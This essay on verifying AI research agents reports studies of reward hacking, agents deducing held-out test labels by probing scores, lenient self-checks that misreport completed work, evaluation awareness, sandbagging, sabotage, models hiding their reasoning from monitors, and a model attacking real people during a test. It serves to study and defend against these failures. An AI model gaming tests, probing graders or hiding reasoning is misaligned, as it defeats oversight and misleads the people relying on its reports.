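Luo and colleagues measured how much logs and code help in detecting faults. For each of their four kinds of fault, they collected 200 projects, half with the fault. Where natural examples were scarce, they planted the fault by hand. A language model then judged which projects were faulty, either from the paper alone or from the paper, logs and code.

| Fault | Correct from the paper alone | Correct with logs and code |
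|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy datasets | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Leakage | 45.5% | 80% |
| Misleading choice of accuracy measure | 49% | 73.5% |
| Reporting only the best results | 53.5% | 70% |
| All four | 51% | 74% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the papers alone were practically useless for this purpose. A paper that reports the best of 20 experiments can look exactly like one that reports the only experiment run, but the log shows all 20.

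With logs and code, the model still wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects and caught 78% of the faulty ones. If 10 papers in 100 had such a fault, it would flag about 8 of those 10 and 27 of the 90 sound ones. That is accurate enough for deciding which papers to read closely, but not for rejecting papers. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small one from 2025, and a stronger model would probably do better. Logs also can't reveal anything the system did not record.

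Conferences mostly judge the paper, which makes acceptance a weak test of an agent. Sakana's AI Scientist v2 had a paper pass review at a workshop in 2025, one of three that entered. Kirgis and colleagues point out that developers can submit many papers and announce only the successes. If a poor paper has a 20% chance of acceptance, then out of ten such papers the chance that at least one gets in is

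1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89.

Human reviewers are also inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if they had been reviewed again.

### AI reviewers

AI reviewers could read far more papers than human reviewers, but *BadScientist* (2025) warns of a closed loop in which AI systems evaluate research that other AI systems wrote. According to *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026), AI reviewers focus on technical validity and pay less attention to novelty than experts do. AI reviewers also differ in strictness. Kirgis and colleagues gave their two agents several AI reviewing tools, and one of these, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts that the others criticised heavily. Both agents then cited the favourable review in their final reports. *How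 Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) concludes that the Stanford tool "cannot be trusted in isolation".

The reviewers that kept rejecting the drafts were right, but this does not show that they can recognise good work. Both papers were poor, so a program that rejected everything would have done just as well. A test of whether they can recognise good work would need to include good papers on similar questions.

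The number of failures in *Into the Unknown*, 114, also depends on the judge. GPT-6 Astra wrote 15 of the papers it judged and gave its own the best marks, passing 11 of them on the honesty conditions. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 judge 30 of the papers again, and it passed twice as many of them as Astra had. Opus rated the same company's agents the most honest, so favouritism probably does not explain Astra's lead, though 30 papers are too few to be sure. Even if twice as many of all 135 papers had passed, about two thirds would still have failed.

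Language models also miss the most common kind of error, in which a number appears in the files but under another description. When Claude Opus 5.5 was given the evidence that the human checkers had seen, it accepted 95% of the properly supported numbers. But it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, and all 19 were errors of this kind.

### Agents that check one another

A second check helps only if its errors are independent of those in the first. Agents often don't meet this condition when they check their own work. In *Into the Unknown*, Claude Fable 5 planned to run a set of experiments at two settings, but the program it wrote to launch them left out four. The model then wrote a second program to check that everything was finished, but this program took its list of experiments from the launcher instead of the plan, so it reported 41 out of 41 complete. Lee and colleagues read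 the records of 64 papers and found overly lenient self-checking in 58.

Using several agents does not necessarily prevent cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. An agent could submit correct code that failed the test, report the fault, or cheat by writing code to pass the faulty test. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated, compared with 33% of those in teams in the first round, before they had any teammates' work to copy.

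Vaid traced the extra cheating to a line in the team instructions stating that code would be accepted if it passed the tests agents could see. When single agents received the same line, 30 of 68 cheated, so being in a team had not caused the first cheating. But teams could still help cheating spread. After the first round, agents could open a file of their teammates' earlier code, marked as accepted if it had passed the tests and rejected if it had not. They would therefore see cheats that satisfied the faulty test marked as accepted and correct code that failed it marked as rejected.

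These were programming problems with a tempting fault, and research teams may behave differently. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, the agent in charge had been told to double-check its subordinates' reports, and it did catch the false ones. But if ten agents have read one another's work and agree on a result, their agreement may be little better evidence than one agent's report. The same was true of agreement among the CASP groups that all built on AlphaFold.

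### Where agents do well

Agents do much better when a program can score each attempt. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of unwanted behaviour in language models, such as deception and flattery, and measured their progress with public tests. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours. Starting the agents off with the researchers' ideas did not improve the results.

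Picking the best of many methods inflates the scores, but the improvements also appeared on a held-out test and in models up to 4.7 times larger. That would be unlikely if the agents had only exploited the original tests. The comparison somewhat favours the agents, because the researchers might have done better with more than a day. Even so, the agents did useful research on a problem with a clear measure of success.

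The AI company Prime Intellect had agents compete to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The starting method took 3,290 steps and the human record was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 did far better than the other agents and also chose and interpreted their experiments better. Even their winning methods combined techniques similar to those already in the literature.

In mathematics, agents have gone well beyond known methods, and formal proof gives them an even clearer test of success. An Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to the model. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), which quotes this account, notes that such simple prompts can hide the human expertise that went into choosing problems, training the model and verifying the solution.

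Newer agents also report their work more honestly. In *Into the Unknown*, none of the 45 papers from Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable 5 met the conditions for honesty, but four of the 15 from the later Opus 5.5 did. If agents keep improving at this rate, the 2026 failure counts will soon be out of date.

### More ideas than tests

Agents can produce papers faster than experts can check them. In *Into the Unknown*, an agent took about 14 hours per paper on average, and the AI judge took about half an hour. Kirgis and colleagues studied only two questions because each review takes an expert days. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question that agents raise for policymakers and science funders.

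If agents speed up the early stages of research but testing takes as long as before, untested ideas will pile up. A laboratory that used to propose and test five ideas a month, and now proposes 20 but still tests five, will have 180 waiting after a year.

Si and colleagues' results suggest that testing only the most promising-looking AI ideas would be a poor way to shorten the queue, since reviewers scored AI ideas much lower once somebody had done the experiments.

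## Which checks carry over to AI research agents

Laboratories that cannot test everything an agent claims could use checks from other sciences, such as blind prediction and planted signals. Scientists developed these checks for programs like AlphaFold, which runs the same calculation whether or not anyone is scoring it. But an AI research agent may detect that it is being tested and act differently, so its test results may not apply to its ordinary work.

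### The argument for using the same checks

Written out as premises, the case for treating agents like earlier programs is this:

1. The correct answer does not depend on the agent.
2. The agent cannot see the answer, work it out from the scoring, or alter it.
3. The cases that people check resemble the cases they don't.
4. The agent behaves the same way whether or not anyone is checking.
5. People can check enough cases to keep up with the agent's output.
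6. What they measure is what the agent's claim is about.
7. So the agent's record on checked cases is a fair guide to the rest.

CASP nearly met these conditions for AlphaFold, except that its proteins were not typical. With research agents, any of the conditions can fail.

### Keeping the answer away from the agent

Some predictions affect the outcome they predict. Khosrowi's *Automating Pursuitworthiness* discusses programs that forecast which research topics will do well. If a funding agency funds the topics that a program predicts will be highly cited, more people will work on them and cite one another. The forecast then comes true partly because somebody made it. Philosophers call this "performativity", and it would make such a program look more accurate than it is. Forecasters can avoid the problem by keeping predictions sealed until the outcome is known.

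More often the answer is fixed, but the agent finds a way to it. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.6 an open problem in AI safety: how to train a strong model when the only available labels come from a weaker one. The problem stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The researchers measured success by the "performance gap recovered":

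(student's score − weak teacher's score) / (score with correct labels − weak teacher's score).

If the weak teacher scores 60% and the strong model would reach 80% with correct labels, a student that scores 70% has recovered half of the gap. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine agents recovered 0.97 of it in five days, for about $18,000.

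The agents did not have the correct labels. They sent their predictions to a separate computer, which returned only a score. But a score can reveal labels. Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no test cases and the score is 80.0%. The agent changes one "yes" to "no" and submits again. If the score rises to 80.1%, the answer was "no", and if it falls to 79.9%, the answer was "yes". Wen and colleagues caught agents doing this for the five cases the agents were least sure of. The researchers had not foreseen it. Limiting the number of submissions stopped this kind of trick only when the limit was very strict, about ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work.

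If an agent can see its test scores while it is still working, the test set is closer to practice material than to held-out data. Wen and colleagues advise testing agents' ideas on entirely new datasets.

### Agents that respond to the test

Developers train many language models by *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts a task, a program called a grader scores the attempt, and the training strengthens whatever scored well. A model could learn to do what the developers wanted or what it predicts the grader will reward. Its behavior looks the same in both cases as long as the grader rewards what the developers wanted.

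Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. The researchers, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run and changed what they believed about the grader:

1. They wrote many artificial documents implying that the grader rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty.
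2. They wrote a matching set that implied the reverse.
3. They trained one copy of the model on each set.
4. They gave both copies a task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

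The late version broke the promise far less often in the right-hand column, whereas a model that followed the leadership's wishes would have broken it more often there. On coding tasks, where the documents described harmless preferences such as a style of quotation mark, the models also sided with the grader more as training went on, though the trend varied from task to task.

These versions had received no safety training, so the percentages probably do not describe the o3 that the public used. But the direction of the change matters when checking research, because an agent with this habit would put its effort into whatever it expected to be checked, whether by a reviewer, an AI judge or a benchmark. Its work could range from excellent to poor depending on how careful the grader was.

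Højmark and colleagues used training documents because telling a model directly what the grader wants can reveal that it is being tested. In one example, GPT-5.5 suspected that such a statement was a test and wrote its code in the style the user preferred. A model's suspicion that it is being tested is called *evaluation awareness*, and is now common. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. The model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

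The figure does not mean that 96% of the model's good behaviour was an act, since a model can suspect a test and do what it would have done anyway. What matters is whether its behaviour differs when it suspects one, and how often it suspects one in ordinary work. Suppose a model misreports results 1% of the time when it suspects a test and 10% of the time when it does not. If it suspects 96% of tests, they will show a rate of

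0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 10% ≈ 1.4%.

If the model suspects a test in only 20% of its ordinary work, the rate there will be 8.2%, about six times the rate in the test. Evaluators could look separately at the cases in which it suspected nothing, but a test with 1,000 cases would include only about 40 of them.

Bad behaviour in a suspected test is easier to interpret. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's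 reasoning mentions a simulation.

Reading an agent's written reasoning helps show why it did something, but this is becoming less reliable. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that let people monitor models are weakening, some faster than they expected. One of these properties is that models need to write out their working to solve hard problems. GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes without writing any working, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving a specified topic out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. A log can therefore show which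 experiments an agent ran, but it may not show why the agent chose to report one of them.

### Small experiments and expensive checking

The work that people can check easily often differs from the work they care about. Chen and colleagues, whose agents reduced unwanted behaviour in language models, let each method train for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. They warn that harder failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days. Wen and colleagues took one of their agents' best ideas from small models to Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's full training system. The improvement was half a point, which could have been noise. They suspect they had not adapted the idea well enough, so it may still be sound, but its success on small models did not show that it would work at larger scale.

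Checking is also slow and expensive. Chen and colleagues' agents produced 1,601 methods. An agent cost roughly $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers in the study earned $150 an hour. If each hour of agent work needed an hour of expert checking at that rate, checking would make up 97% of the cost.

Even an accurate score can measure the wrong thing. On mathematics problems, Wen and colleagues' agents noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually correct. On programming problems, the agents ran the code to see whether it worked. Both methods gave correct labels without using the weak teacher. The high scores were accurate, but they did not show that a strong model can learn from a weak one, which was the point of the research.

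### Forecasting unpublished results

Blind prediction still works well as a check on an agent that may recognise a test. The agent could deliberately do badly, but recognising the test would not help it predict the result of an unpublished experiment.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, suggest using finished research that is newer than an agent's training data, because it contains hard questions with known answers. A test could work like this:

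1. Twenty laboratories each supply ten finished but unpublished experiments, including ones that found no effect.
2. Someone who has not seen the results writes the questions.
3. Each agent gives a probability for every outcome, without internet access.
4. An outside organisation scores all the answers at once and returns no scores before then.

The agents would have to beat a simple guess. If 80% of the experiments found an effect, a program that answered "80%" every time would have a Brier score of 0.16. An agent that gave 85% to the experiments that found one and 60% to those that did not would score

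0.8 × 0.15² + 0.2 × 0.60² = 0.09,

which is clearly better. The organisers would need the unsuccessful experiments, because journals publish fewer of them and an agent trained on journals may expect nearly everything to work.

The test would show which agents have good scientific judgement, and a laboratory with many ideas to test could use those agents' forecasts to decide what to try first. But it would not show whether an agent reports its own work honestly. An agent can correctly judge that a result is probably luck and still report it as a discovery, as Epoch AI's agents did when they reran training and kept the best scores.

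### Rerunning claims on fresh data

A held-out experiment tests the agent's claim itself. Chen and colleagues' study has most of the necessary safeguards. Each agent had to write a short paper describing its method before training a model, and the system froze the text so that the agent could not change the explanation to fit the result. A second program compared the paper with the code and rejected the method if they differed in any important way. The agents were never told that the held-out test existed, and the operating system blocked access to its data.

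After the gains held up on that test, Chen and colleagues used it to choose which methods to examine further. They no longer counted it as untouched for those methods, so they used Petri, a program that questions a model over several turns of conversation, as the final test. The methods did better than the untrained model on Petri in almost every case. When agents worked towards a single benchmark instead of several, the gains did not carry over.

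In other fields, a separate team could collect new data after the agent has committed to its claim, run the agent's code without the agent, and report the first result. The agent should also say how large an effect to expect. Suppose it claims that a new training method adds 3 points to a score that varies by about 1 point from run to run. Five new runs of each method would measure the difference to within

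√(1/5 + 1/5) ≈ 0.6 points,

so a true improvement of 3 points would be obvious. An "improvement" that came from keeping the best of ten identical runs would disappear.

The new data should also come from a different source. Some of the shortcuts that Wen and colleagues' agents found also worked on test data deliberately made different from the training data. For instance, the most common answer to a mathematics problem tends to be right in a new set of problems too. Testing on fresh data reveals a lucky result much more reliably than it reveals a shortcut that works on all the data the researchers think to test.

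### Random audits

When an agent makes thousands of claims, people can check a random sample thoroughly. Suppose auditors examine 60 claims and find nothing wrong. By the binomial formula in Grosso and colleagues' statistics primer, if 5% of all claims were false, the chance of drawing 60 sound ones would be

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046.

If auditors check 60 claims and find no errors, they can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 5%. Among 10,000 claims, up to about 500 could still be false. To lower the limit to 1%, the auditors would need to audit 299 claims without finding an error, and to lower it to 0.1% they would need about 3,000. If they found one error among the 60, the limit would rise to almost 8%.

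The calculation assumes that auditors catch every false claim they examine. If they catch half, the error rate could still be about 10%, or 1,000 false claims, after 60 clean audits.

It also assumes that the agent did not treat the audited claims differently. If an agent is careful only when it expects an audit, any number of clean audits are no evidence about the rest of its work. Auditors have an advantage over people who write special test tasks, because they can choose what to check after the work is finished. The agent first registers every claim with its code and logs, and can no longer change them. The auditors then pick claims at random, so the agent could not have known during the work which ones would be audited. The chance of an audit might make the agent behave well on every claim, which would be a good outcome.

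This works only if every claim can be drawn. Auditors may be tempted to skip claims that would take weeks to check, and an agent could learn that nobody checks those. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 claims are this slow to check. A fair sample of 60 would include about six of them, and finding no errors in those six would show only that the error rate among slow claims is below 39%. Someone who relies mainly on the slow claims should audit more of them.

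If an AI judge has marked all 10,000 claims, auditors can combine its marks with their own random sample using prediction-powered inference.

### Planted faults and auditing games

Auditors can find out how many faults they miss by looking for planted ones. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic planted a fault in a model by training it to do whatever it believed the scoring programs used in training would rate highly, and to conceal this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it. The fourth could only talk to the model, while the others could also examine its internal workings and training data. With only four teams, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 99%.

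In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a larger set of 56 such models. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country or excessive agreement with the user, and does not admit to it when asked. An automated investigator did best with tools that used other models to write varied questions for the model being audited. Its success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the behaviour into the model. Models that had learned it from documents were easier to audit than models that had learned it from examples of the behaviour, and further training against confessing made models harder to audit.

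A detection rate measured on planted faults applies to faults planted in that way, and may be much too high or too low for faults that arise naturally. Physicists face the same problem with particles that nobody has imagined, so Amram and colleagues recommend running several searches that make different assumptions. For an agent, one auditor could rerun the code, another could compare the paper with the logs, and a third could try to reach the same conclusion from the raw data.

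A harder game is to catch models that deliberately perform badly, which researchers call sandbagging. In the trial round of *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), the auditors had 40 person-hours to examine five models, two of which were sandbagging and three of which were ordinary. Like an empty black box in the LHC Olympics, the ordinary models are important because without them an auditor could succeed by accusing everyone. For the main game, the organisers gave the ordinary models odd behaviours as distractions and made the sandbagging more sophisticated. The auditors could not reliably tell which models were sandbagging.

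The game in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) is the closest to checking a research agent. A researcher playing the attacker worked on ten new questions from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and tried to sabotage some of the work. Auditors received the complete record of one project at a time and had trouble telling whether the project was sound.

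A laboratory could build such a test into its ordinary audits. Outsiders would plant faults in 30 of 100 finished projects, then mix all 100 with the projects due for audit. The auditors would not know how many were faulty. If they caught 24 of the 30, they could raise their estimate of the real error rate to allow for the fifth of faults that they miss. If they also flagged 20 of the 70 sound projects, they would know not to reject a paper on one auditor's judgment alone.

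### Asking for an experiment that could fail

An agent usually explains why its method works, and the explanation may be wrong even if the method is good. Mechanistic follow-up tests the explanation by changing the supposed cause. Højmark and colleagues, for example, suspected that the models' behaviour depended on beliefs about the grader, so they changed those beliefs and checked whether the behaviour changed too. They also ran comparisons that set users against developers, with no grader involved. Behaviour in those comparisons changed little over the training run, as expected if the grader was what mattered.

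Suppose an agent reports that a training method adds 3 points because it presents the hard examples first. If so, shuffling the examples should remove most of the gain. The agent would have to predict the result beforehand, for instance that the gain will fall below 1 point. If the gain stays at 3 points after shuffling, the order was not the cause, and someone who put hard examples first when training another model would probably not see the same gain. This kind of test would have caught the mechanisms in Epoch AI's experiment that were described at length but did little.

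The agent should not choose the experiment used to test its explanation, because it may already have run hundreds and have records of which ones come out well. A reviewer could instead list several changes that would each undermine the explanation, have the agent predict the result of each, and then pick one at random to run. The reviewer should also search the logs for earlier runs of the same experiment.

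This check does not require the agent to be honest about its reasons, because the outcome depends on the training method and not on the agent's account of it. As in biology, though, the explanation must be specific enough that a test could show it is wrong, and "it improves the model's representations" is too vague for that.

### When the claim is that a model is safe

All of these checks depend on the answer eventually becoming known. A drug trial ends on a certain date, but in alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as their developers intend, the answer may never come for the most important claims. The claim that a model is safe covers situations that have not come up yet, including some in which the model could do serious harm, and developers cannot create those situations just to see what happens. No amount of good behavior can prove the claim, although a single bad act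 can disprove it.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates empirical work from conceptual work in his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* Empirical work uses experiments, so people can judge it much as they judge other science. Conceptual work, such as deciding what a test result implies about a far more capable model, depends on argument, and people have to judge it by thinking the argument through. Carlsmith expects empirical work to be easier to automate safely and hopes it can then help with the conceptual work.

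The 2026 experiments support the first half of this. Wen and colleagues conclude that automated research is already practical when a program can score the outcome, and that the main difficulty is now designing good measures. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the corrected model scored 65% on a Petri audit of ten kinds of bad behaviour. The released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. Sonnet 5 was trying to raise that same score, so this is weaker evidence than the results on held-out tests.

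The researchers searched all 1,601 records from the main study and confirmed 39 cases of cheating by agents, or 2.4%. In 26 cases the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten the agent made training data that imitated the benchmark, and in eight it tried to mislead the program that approved methods. Some cases involved more than one of these. None of the final methods that the study reported involved cheating. The search may have missed some cases, because Claude Opus 4.8 made the final judgement on each one and the agents ran on the same model, so it may not have recognised some of their tricks as cheating. Chen and colleagues add that the agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

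Bowkis and colleagues, at AISI, are more sceptical about the plan as a whole. They argue that even if the agents did not sabotage the research, developers would still have to combine many studies into an overall judgement of whether the next model is safe, and people are systematically bad at this. Training agents on human approval would make matters worse, because the remaining errors would be the ones people tend not to notice. Agents may also make mistakes that no human would, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing to the model under test what the test is for.

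Their strongest argument concerns studies that share an assumption. Suppose that a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A safe model passes every study, and an unsafe one has a 50% chance of passing each. If the studies are independent, an unsafe model will pass all ten only once in 1,024 times, so after ten passes the chance that the model is unsafe is about 0.1%. Now suppose that all ten rest on one theory of how models behave, and that there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and an unsafe model would pass everything. The chance of an unsafe model passing all ten is then

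0.1 + 0.9 / 1,024 ≈ 0.101,

and the chance that the model is unsafe after ten passes is about 9%. Agents could run another hundred studies under the same theory and the figure would hardly move. A single study that did not depend on the theory would help more.

The optimists and the sceptics disagree less than their titles suggest. Chen and colleagues cite the sceptical argument and limit their conclusions to failures that people know how to measure. Bowkis and colleagues accept that agents can do well on tasks with clear criteria. The two sides still disagree about whether success on measurable problems will carry over to problems that can't be measured. Wen and colleagues hope that a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision would let people train agents on tasks that nobody can score. Bowkis and colleagues say that developers would have to either predict how such training generalises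 or break hard judgements into parts that people can check, and that neither approach is ready. They propose testing both on problems that experts can judge and non-experts cannot, so that the experts' verdict can serve as ground truth.

For now, the checks carry over to a claim such as "this method reduces deception on tests that the agent never saw", but not to "this model is safe", which goes beyond anything they measure.

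### Letting AI choose the questions

Khosrowi's main concern is with programs that recommend what scientists should study. AlphaFold carries out a task that people have chosen. A program that proposes research topics takes over part of the choosing, and Khosrowi raises four questions about whether it should:

- Can such programs guide research successfully, and how would anyone know?
- By what standards do they judge a topic to be promising, and are those the right ones?
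- Can they lead to anything truly new?
- How can they take account of the social, moral and political values that affect what science is for?

The first is difficult because when scientists follow a recommendation and make a modest discovery, nobody knows what they would have found otherwise. A funding agency could get some evidence by drawing up a list of AI-recommended projects and a list of projects chosen by experts, funding a random half of each, and having people who don't know which list each project came from assess the results years later.

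The assessors would still need a standard. Khosrowi describes SciMuse, a system that generated 4,400 research ideas, which more than a hundred leaders of research groups rated for interest. Nearly a quarter received one of the top two marks out of five. SciMuse's developers then trained programs to predict these ratings, for when experts are too expensive to ask. But an interesting idea may not work, and reviewers have overrated AI ideas before. Other systems predict which topics will be highly cited, but citations measure popularity.

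The standard also affects how new the ideas can be. Programs trained on published papers learn only from research that somebody chose to do, got funded and published. If they recommend whatever resembles it, they will mostly suggest work that people would have done anyway. Some developers have tried to correct for this. Khosrowi describes a system for materials science and medicine that uses data on who has worked with whom, and can look for promising ideas that researchers are unlikely to think of.

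Even if these systems had a better record of predictions, the question about values would remain. Whether to study a rare disease that kills children or a common one that causes back pain depends partly on what people owe one another, and a program's ranking of the two implies a position on this even if its developers never discussed it. Khosrowi does not settle how far AI should set research agendas, and notes that it is still unclear whether scientists will adopt these systems.
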